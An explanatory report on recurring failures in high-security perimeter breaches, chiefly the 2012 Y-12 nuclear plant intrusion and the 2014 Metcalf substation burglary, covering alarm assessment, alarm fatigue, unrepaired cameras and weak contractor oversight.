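# Recurring failure patterns in investigations of high-security perimeter breaches

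## How a guarded perimeter is meant to stop an intruder

Nuclear plants, air bases, seats of government and large power substations all rely on fences, sensors, cameras and guards to keep people out. Intruders occasionally get through, and the official inquiries that usually follow reach similar findings even when the sites have little in common. Those findings matter to companies that train advanced AI models, because their data centers also hold something worth stealing.

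The break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on July 28, 2012, drew an unusual number of investigators. Y-12 processes and stores uranium for the American nuclear arsenal. Private contractors run it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. Planned security spending at the plant was about $150 million that fiscal year. Y-12 had long been known as one of the most secure facilities in the country, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

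### The night of July 28, 2012

The intruders were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57. They opposed nuclear weapons and wanted to protest at the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, the vault where Y-12 keeps its bomb-grade uranium.

*Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms* (Huotari, 2012) details the intruders' route, drawing on a federal agent's sworn affidavit. They came from the north, crossed a boundary fence with "No Trespassing" signs, climbed a partly wooded hill and passed a second boundary fence on the ridge. They then walked about 600 meters, crossing a road that plant employees use, to the Perimeter Intrusion Detection and Assessment System (PIDAS), a belt of parallel fences with sensors and cameras covering the ground between them. They cut a hole in the first eight-foot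 fence, crawled through and set off numerous alarms between the fences. They cut the second fence, severing alarm wires, and then the third.

The guards, called the protective force at American nuclear sites, knew at once that alarms had gone off. An officer at a post inside the uranium store checked the zone with a camera. It showed two of the three intruders, already through the outermost fence and working on the next, but the Office of Inspector General found that the officer missed them on the screen. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. No guard saw the intruders in person until they had made holes in all three fences.

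At the building, the three intruders sprayed slogans, threw blood on a wall, hung banners, lit candles and struck the concrete with hammers. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was a maintenance crew. When a guard finally drove up, the three offered him bread, read a statement aloud and surrendered. He did little to control the scene until a supervisor arrived. A lieutenant then locked down the whole protected area.

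Accounts differ on the number of fences. Justice Department prosecutors and the inspector general counted three. Judge Raymond Kethledge counted four layers in *USA v. Michael Walli* (2015), the appeals court opinion that threw out the sabotage convictions. He presumably included a boundary fence. He put the damage at about $8,000. The government shut the plant for 15 days to find out what had gone wrong.

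### How long it took

The official documents give few precise times. The inspector general's published report places the break-in in the "early morning hours" and gives no clock time for any step. The appeals court places it "in the dark of night." The Department of Energy had classified the response times. It later declassified them for this one event in a *National Security Information Declassification Decision*, a short form that clears "the actual response time and time ranges" for disclosure without stating them.

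Both ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 22* and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the guards' arrival at around 4:30 a.m. Walli, one of the intruders, said that the group had been at the plant for at least two hours. An NNSA official declined to comment on that figure to Oak Ridge Today (2012). The Arms Control Association's *Security Breached at HEU Facility* also reports that more than two hours passed before guards apprehended the group.

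Rice told a reporter for the Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities* that the approach took a few hours, with the three of them ducking whenever a guard vehicle drove by. Cutting through the fences took only about 15 minutes, and they then had roughly another 15 minutes at the building before the first guard appeared. These figures are roughly consistent, giving two hours or more for the whole trip and about half an hour from when they reached the fences. But they are rough estimates, which she made from memory some six weeks later.

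### Detection, assessment, delay and response

A fence can delay a determined intruder but cannot keep one out forever. A guarded perimeter must therefore be designed so that guards can use the delay to stop the intruder. This requires four things to happen.

Detection comes first, when a sensor, a camera or a person registers that something is there. Assessment is finding out what caused the alarm, by camera or by sending someone to look. Delay is the time that fences, doors and distance add to the intrusion. Response is the arrival of the guards, and response time runs from a confirmed alarm until enough of them are in place to stop the intruder, which one officer in a patrol car may be unable to do.

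The condition for success is a single inequality:

assessment time + response time < delay still ahead of the intruder when first detected

Suppose an intruder needs 2 minutes to get through an outer fence with sensors, 1 minute to cross open ground, 2 minutes to get through an inner fence and 7 minutes to open a vault door, for a total of 12 minutes. The guards need 1 minute to assess an alarm and 6 to respond. If a sensor detects the intruder at the start of the outer fence, the guards arrive with 5 minutes to spare. If nobody detects the intruder until work starts on the vault door, only 7 minutes remain, and the guards arrive as the door opens. Designers call the last place where detection still leaves enough time the critical detection point. A sensor beyond that point can help guards catch a thief on the way out, but its alarm comes too late for them to keep anyone from the target.

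If the invented site had another fence outside all the sensors that took 30 minutes to cross, the intruder's journey would grow from 12 minutes to 42. The guards would still have only 12 minutes to respond, because they would not learn of the intruder until the sensor fence. Delay before detection therefore helps only to the extent that it deters people from trying.

At Y-12, the hill, the tall grass, the boundary fences and the 600-meter walk delayed three people, one of them in her eighties, by a few hours. But in the affidavit the alarms begin at the PIDAS, so the guards could not have used that time. By Rice's figures, the guards then had at most 15 minutes before the intruders reached the wall, while assessment and response together took about 30. They would have had to be at least twice as fast just to meet the intruders there.

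Detection itself had worked, though this was unclear in the first weeks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Unprecedented security breach at the key U.S. HEU storage facility* (2012) noted conflicting accounts of whether the PIDAS had properly registered the intrusion. The inspector general's inquiry later established that the alarms had sounded. Two months before the break-in, a Department of Energy assessment had credited the site with a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this, but pointed out that the assessment had looked only at the alarm system.

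The failure occurred at assessment. One camera that covered the spot had been out of service for about six months, and the officer using the other one missed what it showed. Time spent working out what an alarm means leaves the guards less time to drive to the intruder. At the invented site, if an officer takes 6 minutes to check an alarm instead of 1, the guards arrive too late even if every sensor works.

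Adding sensors helps less when the same few officers judge all the alarms, because whatever leads them to dismiss the first alarm will probably lead them to dismiss the second. Two lines of sensors that each catch 90 percent of intruders let only 1 in 100 past both if the lines are independent. The operator of Y-12 wrote afterwards that the series of alarms "suggested a pathway was being followed," according to an account in the Times Free Press. Protocol required a patrol to go to the point of the break-in, yet nobody confronted the three intruders before they reached the protected area.

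The inequality also depends on what the intruder wants. The activists wanted to reach the outside of the building, so their delay ended at its wall. A thief after the uranium would still have had to get through the vault, which the three only chipped. Someone planning to set off explosives against the wall, a possibility the Center for Public Integrity raised, would have needed to get no farther than the activists did. The same half hour can therefore be a total failure against a bomber and perhaps a tolerable one against a thief, depending on the vault's delay time, which is not in the public record.

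### Nuisance alarms and false alarms

Most alarms on a long fence are not caused by intruders. Nuisance alarms have a real but harmless cause, such as an animal, the wind or a maintenance crew. False alarms have no outside cause; the equipment produces them by itself.

False alarms and nuisance alarms call for different repairs. A site with many false alarms has faulty equipment and should fix or replace it. A site with many nuisance alarms may have working sensors placed too close to a tree, or work crews who arrive without telling the guards. If the site counts both kinds together, it cannot tell which problem it has. Inquiry reports often fail to distinguish them. The inspector general's report on Y-12 uses only the term "false alarms," while the plant's own May 2013 security update, described in *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013), refers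 to "false and nuisance alarms."

A loose wire, a deer and a man with bolt cutters can all produce the same signal, so the officer at the console cannot tell them apart without assessing the alarm. The hammering at Y-12 was not an electronic alarm, but the guards treated it like a nuisance alarm. They assumed from experience that the cause was harmless and did not check.

### Who investigates, and what they leave out

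Several kinds of investigator look into a breach like this one, with different powers and different reasons to be careful about what they publish.

An inspector general is an independent watchdog inside a government department. In the United States, inspectors general have a right to their department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors, but they can only recommend changes. At Y-12 the office had an odd double role, since its own special agents arrested the three activists and its staff then examined the guards' failure to stop them. Staff interviewed officials, guards and alarm station operators, and published within about a month. Because they worked so quickly, they repeated what NNSA officials told them about repair times at other sites without verifying it. They gave management further details that they left out of the public version for security reasons. POGO's *Break-In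 Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds* observed that the public version identified none of the personnel involved and did not mention any discipline.

Regulators have more force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American commercial reactors, can inspect a plant, fine its owner or order it to shut down. It does not regulate security at Y-12, a Department of Energy site that the department inspects itself. A month after the break-in, the department sent inspectors to run exercises and test the guards' knowledge. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the written test and its answers had leaked.

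The NNSA was also the contractor's customer, and it gave the operator, B&W Y-12, 30 days to show why it should keep its contract. The company replied with a 102-page report. Oak Ridge Today's *B&W Y-12 says it has made compelling case to keep contract* (2012) says the company declined to release the report because of "sensitivities related to security," but a newspaper obtained it. An operator knows its site better than any outsider and can order its own employees to talk. It also has the most to lose, and B&W Y-12 attributed many of the failures to the separate company that supplied the guards. The more careful inquiries of this type use root cause analysis, which separates the immediate error from the conditions that made it likely. The NNSA was finishing a root cause analysis of Y-12 when the inspector general's report came out.

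Legislatures investigate last and most publicly. Committees of Congress can subpoena witnesses and question them under oath, and two subcommittees of the U.S. House of Representatives held hearings on Y-12 in the second week of September 2012. Committees can also ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to look beyond one incident. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014), for example, reviewed the NNSA's whole security program. British parliamentary committees have a formal power to call for people and papers, though they seldom need to use it.

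These bodies publish a fair amount about who misread what, but much less about response times and the delay that a given barrier provides, because those details would help an attacker. Readers can usually tell which link of the chain failed, but seldom by how many minutes, so the time condition is hard to test.

### The other cases and the five patterns

Besides Y-12, four later break-ins come up repeatedly in this report. In August 2014 thieves cut their way into the Metcalf electricity substation in California, where gunmen had shot at the transformers 16 months earlier, and took construction equipment. The next month a man with a knife climbed the White House fence, ran across the lawn, entered through the front door and got as far as the East Room. In February 2021 an unauthorized man got past the main gate of Joint Base Andrews, the Maryland home of the president's aircraft, and boarded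 a parked government jet. In June 2025 activists rode electric scooters onto the airfield at RAF Brize Norton in England and sprayed paint into the engines of two military aircraft.

The five patterns are ignored alarms, unrepaired equipment, cost-cutting by contractors, the assumption that an intruder is harmless, and slow escalation. Escalation means each step from noticing something odd to a full response, including checking, reporting, dispatching and locking down. When sensors are broken or alarms are ignored, guards detect an intruder further inside the perimeter, where less remains to delay them. Guards also take longer to assess and respond when they assume the intruder is harmless or when the chain of command is slow. Cost-cutting can affect either side of the inequality, by thinning the patrols or by leaving out a barrier.

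## Alarms that staff have learned to ignore

In some breaches, the sensors work and the alarm reaches someone on duty, who decides the cause is harmless without checking. Almost every earlier alarm was harmless, so they believe they are judging from experience.

When an operator is watching a working alarm system but does not believe it, repairing sensors or adding staff does not help. Those measures address different failures, in which a dead sensor sends no signal or nobody is at the console to judge the signals that arrive. Staff who tire of alarms sometimes silence them altogether, as at the White House in 2014.

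The Department of Energy's glossary of directives reserves the term "nuisance alarm" for alarms with a "known stimulus." Staff who have learned to ignore alarms immediately apply the term to unexplained ones.

### The burglary at Metcalf

Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) owns the Metcalf substation south of San Jose. Its state regulator ordered it to investigate the August 2014 burglary there, and a redacted copy of PG&E's *2014 Internal Electric Incident Review* is public. Metcalf had fence sensors, cameras, lights and contract guards with orders to patrol the perimeter continuously. PG&E had added some of these measures after gunmen attacked the site in 2013.

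The thieves started in a construction yard next to the substation, outside its security perimeter. A separate vendor watched the yard by camera, and its alarms did not feed into PG&E's Security Control Center, where operators handle alarms from many sites. Yard alarms went off at 10:10, 10:12 and 10:52 p.m. on August 26. The control center learned of an alarm there and called the guards at Metcalf, who confirmed that they were on site and did nothing more. The guards and the control center later disagreed about whether the center had asked the guards to do anything, and PG&E could not determine which account was correct.

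Another yard alarm followed at 11:49 p.m. The vendor's operator attributed one of the night's alarms to shifting material and closed it as a false alarm. PG&E's narrative says this was the 11:49 alarm, but the chronology at the back of the same document says it was an earlier one. Shifting material would have made it a nuisance alarm rather than a false one, and the readable text doesn't mention anyone checking whether anything had shifted.

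At 2:02 a.m. a sensor on the substation fence went off. The console operator at the control center checked a camera, saw nothing and cleared the alarm. The operator then dealt with alarms from elsewhere until 2:18, when the fence alarmed again, apparently in the same zone (the redactions hide the zone numbers). The operator again checked a camera, saw nothing and cleared the alarm. Eight more fence alarms followed. PG&E redacted the total in its narrative, but the chronology numbers the alarms from one to ten, and the narrative puts them all within 41 minutes. The readable parts show only three camera checks for the ten alarms, and none after the last two.

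A construction foreman saw the cut in the fence at 6 a.m., but PG&E's security department did not hear about it for more than an hour. PG&E first told the regulator that the cut was discovered between about 6:30 and 7:15. The thieves took $38,651 worth of construction tools, including a plasma cutter, a compressor and several power tools marked "broken." Utility Dive reported that police had made no arrests by the time the regulator fined the company a year later.

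### What PG&E blamed

In a press release on the day of the burglary, PG&E (2014) gave "human error" as the apparent cause. In the later review, PG&E found that the operator had not responded properly to the alarms and that the guards had not made their patrols. It attributed both failures to inadequate training and supervision by management.

The control center had no documents showing that its operators had been trained for their duties. New operators spent two weeks supervised by an experienced colleague. On the night of the breach, one operator was at lunch, no supervisor was on shift, and nobody had properly briefed the operator handling the Metcalf alarms. PG&E had also cut the position of a roving supervisor, who might have noticed the missing patrols.

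Workload was another cause. The control center had started with a small set of cameras and added more every month, and its operators had to use several computer systems that were not integrated. PG&E attributed much of the workload to a redacted item, presumably alarms, that "typically" came from perimeter equipment and resulted directly from a lack of maintenance. The company had known about the alarm and training problems since its evaluations after the 2013 attack, and had scheduled the fixes for the end of 2014.

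The California Public Utilities Commission found in its *Citation for Violations of the Public Utilities Code* (2015) that PG&E had "multiple opportunities to identify an intrusion" that night. It fined the company $50,000, the statutory maximum for one day's violation.

This does not conclusively show that the operator had learned to ignore alarms. The operator looked three times, and PG&E's main diagnosis was missing training. An operator who never learned to call a guard after repeated alarms would leave the same log as one who had learned not to bother. The number of alarms the control center received between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m. would help distinguish the two, but PG&E redacted it. Still, the heavy load of maintenance-related alarms is the condition this pattern requires. The Y-12 officer who silenced a local alarm without looking outside is a clearer example.

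### What one alarm is worth

An operator who distrusts a single alarm is usually right, and Bayes' rule gives the reason. The rule describes how evidence should change the odds of something:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is an intruder ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

Suppose a fence zone produces one harmless alarm an hour, an intruder tries it once in ten years, and its sensor detects 90 percent of intruders. These figures are invented because PG&E's are not public. Ten years contain about 128,000 periods of 41 minutes, the length of the Metcalf sequence. Only one of them has an intruder, so the odds of an intruder in any given period, before any alarm, are about 1 to 128,000.

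The chance of at least one alarm in the stretch is about 0.9 if an intruder is present and still about 0.5 if not, because harmless alarms are so common. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an intruder by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or a little under 2, to about 1 to 70,000. An operator who dismissed every such alarm would be right about 70,000 times for each time he was wrong.

The sensor in this example is good, but its alarms are poor evidence of an intrusion because intruders are so rare. More diligent operators would not change this.

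### What ten alarms are worth

Ten alarms from one zone are much stronger evidence, at least if harmless alarms arrive independently of one another. At one an hour, the average number in 41 minutes is m = 41/60, or about 0.68. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, gives the chance of ten or more:

P(10 or more) = 1 − the sum, for k from 0 to 9, of e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

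This comes to about 3.3 in a billion. Suppose, in the operator's favor, that only 1 intruder in 100 would set off as many as ten alarms. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then 0.01 divided by 3.3 billionths, or about 3 million. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 128,000 by this ratio gives odds of about 24 to 1 in favor of an intruder.

The blank camera images should lower those odds, but not by enough. If the camera would show an intruder half the time in the dark, three independent blank views would cut the odds to about 3 to 1, and few security managers would decide against sending a guard at those odds. The true reduction would be smaller because the views are not independent; they all come from the same camera pointed at the same dark fence.

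Chance clusters become more common when staff in one room monitor many fences. With 1,000 such zones, ten independent alarms within 41 minutes would occur in some zone every two or three years. That is still rare enough to justify sending someone each time.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that false alarms are independent, when one cause can produce many of them. Wind can shake a fence repeatedly, a loose connection can trigger a sensor all night, and a deer can graze beside a fence for a while. Suppose a zone has a problem like these 1 percent of the time and produces 15 alarms an hour while it lasts. Harmless causes would then produce a run of ten or more alarms in about 1 stretch in 175. Even if every intruder set off ten alarms, such a run would be caused by an intruder only about once in 700 times. The figure of 3 in a billion therefore applies only to an idealized fence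 and is not the probability that the Metcalf operator was unlucky.

Operators can use evidence to judge which explanation applies. Wind tends to disturb many zones at once, while a person cutting a fence disturbs one or two. *A Nuisance Alarm Data System for Evaluation of Intrusion Detectors* (Ream, 1990) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory that tests security equipment, recorded the weather at the time of each alarm. At Metcalf, PG&E had repaired and calibrated the fence system the year before the burglary and concluded that it worked as designed during the burglary, which makes a fault less likely.

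The operator did not need to know whether an intruder or a faulty sensor had caused the alarm, because both required sending someone. A faulty sensor left that stretch of fence without reliable detection, so someone had to watch it until a technician came. Only weather would have justified sending no one, and an operator can check the weather in seconds.

### Experiments on the "cry wolf" effect

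Psychologists have tested many times whether people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, answering about a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10 percent responded to every alarm or to none.

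Probability matching, which means responding to alarms only about as often as they are true, is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike, because staff can't pick out the true ones. On a fence where 1 alarm in 70,000 is real, they would almost certainly miss it. But *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) showed in four experiments with 256 people that ignoring alarms is not always irrational. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged containers of possibly bad product. They did other work at the same time, and their pay depended on their score. The alarm always caught 80 percent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The experiments varied only how common bad containers were, so that between 10 and 90 percent of alarms were true.

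In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. Those whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time ended up acting on about 16 percent of them. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Ignoring alarms was their best strategy because the scoring penalized a missed bad container no more than a needless intervention, but it would not be the best strategy at a nuclear plant.

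In the second experiment, 80 people could check each alarm. A check took about eight seconds, kept them from their other task and always gave the right answer. People now rarely ignored alarms. Even those whose alarms were wrong 90 percent of the time checked nearly all of them, and 98 percent of their decisions about alarms were correct. In a third experiment, with 60 people, the check took about 14 seconds, and the results changed little. In the fourth, another 60 people had an extra task, and participants again ignored alarms. In the group with the least reliable alarms, 3 of 12 people ignored more than 90 percent of them.

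These results fit Metcalf well. The operator there checked the alarm, but was busy, and the camera was much less reliable than the perfect check in the laboratory.

The main counter-evidence comes from computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared 25 people who judged login alerts of which half were false with 26 people whose alerts were 86 percent false. Each person judged 50 alerts. The group with more false alerts took about 40 percent longer and escalated many more harmless ones, but it did not miss significantly more attacks. Its median participant caught 86 percent of them, against 83 percent in the other group. This is only partly reassuring for staff on a long, dull night shift at a substation, because one alert in seven was still real, participants could check every alert against a guide, and they finished within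 an hour.

Researchers at Sandia tried to approximate that situation. In *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, Speed, Wooy and colleagues (2018) had 58 people search for a letter T in 1,000 displays, with seven seconds for each. For one group, only the final display contained a target, and 1 of its 14 members found it. This result is hard to interpret because the task was difficult even when targets were common. People who saw a target in half the displays detected only about half of the targets. In the group with targets in one display in ten, nobody found the final target, which the researchers could not explain.

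A follow-up, *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021), replaced the letters with video clips of alarms on a simulated perimeter, set off by birds, weather, animals and the occasional attacker. The researchers could recruit only 12 people, none of them as security professionals, and concluded that the clips were too easy. Participants still drifted toward answering "no threat" as attacks became rarer, as expected, but the small sample makes this only weak evidence.

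*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports a survey in which 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Evidence from driving is more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings about equally often regardless of the false alarm rate.

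Together, the experiments show that the cry-wolf effect is real but avoidable. People ignore unreliable alarms mainly when they can't check them or have too much else to do. No experiment has made intrusions nearly as rare as they are at a real fence, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### What the remedies cost

The cheapest way to reduce nuisance alarms is to make the sensors less sensitive. But designers normally set thresholds low to avoid missing anything, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

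*The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016) presents a Sandia model that assumes a sensor's daily alarms rise with the square of its chance of detecting an intruder. By its formula, turning a sensor down from 90 percent detection to 60 percent cuts its alarms from about 10 a day to about 4, but raises the share of intruders it misses from 10 to 40 percent. The operator still has no good reason to believe any single alarm, because real alarms have fallen by a third and harmless ones by only a bit more than half, which makes the remaining alarms barely more believable.

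Better sensors avoid this trade-off but cost money. Russell and Stern, in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics*, argue that every site with current commercial sensors probably has too many nuisance alarms, and propose software that looks for deliberate movement. A company in PG&E's position, where neglect was causing some of the alarms, may do better to pay for maintenance first. Neither measure will make a single alarm convincing. Even with a tenth as many harmless alarms, the hypothetical fence zone would still have more than 9,000 of them for every intruder.

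People do seem to respond to more of their alarms when there are fewer of them. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared two groups, with 30 participants in total. One group's patient monitors were adjusted to the patients' conditions, and that group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. The same approach on a fence would mean tuning each zone to its own trees and traffic, and measuring how each adjustment affects detection.

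More operators can handle the alarms that remain. At 45 seconds per alarm, one person working nonstop could assess 1,920 a day. But alarms arrive unevenly, so a queue forms well below that limit, and an intruder's alarm waits behind the harmless ones. Bandlow and colleagues added a delay of 10 to 20 seconds for operators who had lost trust in a busy system. At the highest alarm rates, a single operator never caught up, and the chance of stopping an intruder fell to zero. The delay made two operators noticeably less effective but did not affect three or more.

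In the model, the chance of stopping an intruder also depends heavily on the operators' judgment. If they always judged alarms correctly, a design with 184 sensors and two operators could reach an 80 percent chance. If they were right only 60 percent of the time, that design could not reach the target with any number of operators. A design with 324 sensors could, but with four operators it cost $105 million over ten years. All the inputs are hypothetical, and the model treats alarms as independent, so it probably understates the backlog of alarms during a storm.

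Grouping alarms addresses the problem at Metcalf, where the operator faced ten separate entries that nobody considered together. In 2010, PG&E had identified the need for software to combine and rank its alarms. It asked vendors for proposals in October 2013 and was due to have the system running by the third quarter of 2015. Grouping also creates a risk, because an operator can dismiss a whole group with one click. In high wind, the operator may miss a real alarm because it is added to a group already attributed to the weather.

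The last remedy is a firm rule that someone must investigate every alarm. Manzey and colleagues recommend mandatory responses where operators cannot verify an alarm and a miss would be much worse than a wasted response. Airline pilots, for example, must obey collision warnings without debating whether the system is right. But such a rule requires enough staff to follow it. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates that examining every false alert from one type of network monitoring would take more than 37,000 analysts per shift. A fence would need far fewer people, but one alarm an hour in each of ten zones, at ten minutes per visit, would still occupy nearly two guards full-time.

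A narrower rule, under which a guard must go to a zone only when it produces five alarms within 40 minutes, would take up much less of the guards' time. If each zone averaged one harmless alarm an hour, each independent of the others, a guard would go to each zone needlessly about once every eight or nine days, and also on some windy nights. At Metcalf, a guard would have set out before 2:41 a.m., more than three hours before the foreman arrived. Nobody has established when the thieves left, so the guard might have arrived after they had gone and found only the hole.

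PG&E's first fixes were mostly about people. It wrote new alarm procedures and trained operators on them within about two weeks. By mid-November it had replaced both the guard company and the company that staffed the control center, and the changes included "increased staffing and supervision," according to a list published in *PGE Fined for Security Breakdown* (Holden, 2015). Supervision was probably the most important of these fixes, since the guards at Metcalf already had a clear rule to patrol and had not followed it. A rule requiring only a camera check for each alarm would have achieved little there, because the operator had checked the cameras, but it was dark and the images had deteriorated for lack of regular servicing and cleaning.

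## Cameras and sensors left broken

Y-12 had also neglected its cameras. The fixed camera covering the spot where the three activists cut the fences had been out of service for about six months, and many people at the site knew it.

In this pattern, a known fault stays unrepaired because a substitute makes it seem tolerable. The substitute is usually a compensatory measure, such as sending a guard to check an area whose camera is out. An unnoticed fault needs a different remedy, because managers cannot schedule a repair until a test reveals it. Missing equipment, such as an extra barrier that the NNSA dropped from the plans for Y-12's uranium store, is a matter of design and money rather than repair.

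Other sites have also had broken equipment, such as a faulty gate that contributed to the breach at Joint Base Andrews. But the Y-12 investigators published unusually detailed findings on why the repairs did not happen.

### A day's work left for six months

The repairs were easy. Glenn Podonsky, who ran the Department of Energy's internal inspection office, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2012 that two cameras had been out. One needed internal repairs that took 24 hours. The other had a tripped circuit breaker that someone only had to switch back on. Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, suspected that a closer look would reveal more than a tripped breaker, but could not confirm it.

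It is unclear which of the two cameras had been out for six months, and *Tough Questions on Weapons Lab Security Breach at House Hearing* (2012), a summary by the American Institute of Physics, does not settle the question. *Y-12 security breach ‘obvious dereliction of duty’* (Huotari, 2012) distinguishes a camera that might have been turned off from a device that had not worked for at least six months, which would suggest that the device was the camera with the internal fault. Either way, the repair took a day or less once somebody treated it as urgent.

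Y-12's repairs were delayed partly because of its priority ratings. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that the site rated its cameras "security significant," which allowed it to put off repairs. The Pantex plant in Texas, where the NNSA assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, rated its cameras "critical," and the department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours.

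The lower rating is hard to defend, because a sensor alarm is of little use until someone finds out what caused it. Representative Lee Terry made this point at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, and Daniel Poneman, the deputy secretary of energy, agreed that the cameras were critical. Poneman said the plant's operating contractor would have proposed the rating and that federal staff should have known about it. Y-12 changed the rating within 24 hours of the break-in.

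Even a higher rating might not have been enough. The NNSA's own policy set no repair times. A senior contractor official told the inspectors that critical items were supposed to be repaired within 5 to 10 days, but the inspectors could find no such rule, and the official later conceded that this was a goal, not a requirement. The department's 24-hour rule covered only the start of a repair, so a technician could meet it by opening the camera housing and ordering a part.

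Repairs also fell behind because the technicians had to install a new alarm system while maintaining the existing equipment. Contractor officials said that staffing had not increased.

### What the tests and lists missed

Y-12 tested its equipment, but the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that the tests checked only whether a device was sending a "feed." A camera could pass while one of its other functions was broken. One such function had failed on a device near the break-in. The inspectors did not publicly identify the function, but they thought it would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the sensor zone. Neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken.

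That fault was unknown, but it also undermined the response to known faults, because managers who choose substitutes from a list of broken equipment will not cover a failure that is missing from it.

Contractor and federal officials both received a daily report of all degraded equipment, but nobody worked out whether the outages together had weakened the security of a whole building or area. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), subcommittee chairman Michael Turner complained that warnings reached the NNSA's site office daily or weekly and "no one reacted." Thomas D'Agostino, who headed the NNSA, told the U.S. House of Representatives that with too many indicators, "the real indicator gets lost in the noise."

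His explanation resembles the problem of the operator with too many alarms. A manager who gets a list of broken cameras every morning and sees no harm come of it has the same reasons to stop reading closely. But the manager has all day to think about the list, while the operator may have less than a minute for an alarm.

When guards came on duty, no one told them which equipment was out, and they often discovered an outage only when they tried to use the device to check an alarm. On the night of the break-in, with the fixed camera out, the officer inside the uranium store checked the fence with a movable one, which was probably the quickest way to look. NNSA procedures allowed officers to assess alarms with a movable camera only when it was locked in position, though protective force officials told the inspectors they had thought this use was acceptable.

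The officer missed the intruders on the movable camera, so a working fixed camera might have made no difference that night. The failed function is probably a more damaging finding than the broken fixed camera, although the public cannot check the inspectors' account of what that function would have done.

### What a dead camera costs in minutes

The effect of an outage depends on how much time the substitute takes. Suppose an intruder sets off a fence sensor with 8 minutes of delay still ahead. An officer needs 30 seconds to check the camera, and the guards then need 5 minutes to respond:

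0.5 + 5 = 5.5 minutes, which is less than 8

The guards arrive with 2.5 minutes to spare. Now suppose the camera is out, and the compensatory measure is to send a guard to look, which takes 5 minutes:

5 + 5 = 10 minutes, which is more than 8

The guards arrive 2 minutes too late, even though the sensor worked and everyone followed the procedure. These numbers are invented because the real ones for Y-12 are not public. They are also slightly pessimistic, since a guard who goes to look may delay the intruder.

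If guards take 5 minutes to respond, assessment can take up to 3 minutes before they are too late. A guard posted within sight of the broken camera's zone would easily meet that limit, but one who has to drive across the site would not. An outage list might record both as "compensatory measure in place."

The site could also send the whole response team to every alarm from that zone without waiting for someone to check it. The team would then arrive in time, after 5 minutes. But if the zone often produced harmless alarms, the team would probably stop hurrying.

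### How a substitute becomes permanent

Compensatory measures are meant to be temporary. Friedman told the U.S. House of Representatives that those at Y-12 had been in place "much too long" and were no longer a short-term fix. One federal official at the site told his inspectors that managers weighing risk and cost might decide never to repair a device, which would make the compensatory measure permanent.

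Repairs get delayed because they compete with other work for a technician's time, while a guard who can check the area is already on the payroll. Once a guard has that job, the outage no longer looks like a gap, and each week without an incident makes the arrangement look more adequate. A camera can stay broken for six months without anyone deciding that it should, because each day something else seems more urgent.

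The measures that substitute for broken cameras may also be weaker than the paperwork suggests. *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says* (Huotari, 2012) describes a letter that the NNSA's contracting officer, Jill Albaugh, sent the plant's operator two weeks after the break-in. She wrote that many cameras had not been working, that proper substitute measures were not in place, and that the operator had delayed repairs unnecessarily. Her findings were preliminary, but they are hard to reconcile with the account of federal officials, who said they had not intervened because of the substitute measures.

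Those officials told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that they could not press for repairs as long as the contractor had identified the faults and put compensatory measures in place. One said they had been instructed not to evaluate "how" contractors did their work, only whether the mission got done. The compensatory measures at Y-12 therefore gave the area some protection but also removed what the officials saw as their only grounds for complaint.

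Their belief came from a change in how the NNSA supervised its contractors. From 2007, contractors had to assess their own performance, and federal staff checked the results. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013) describes further reforms in 2009 and 2010, meant to let contractors design their own safety and security programs without "excessive federal oversight." Federal staff at the sites called this approach "eyes on, hands off."

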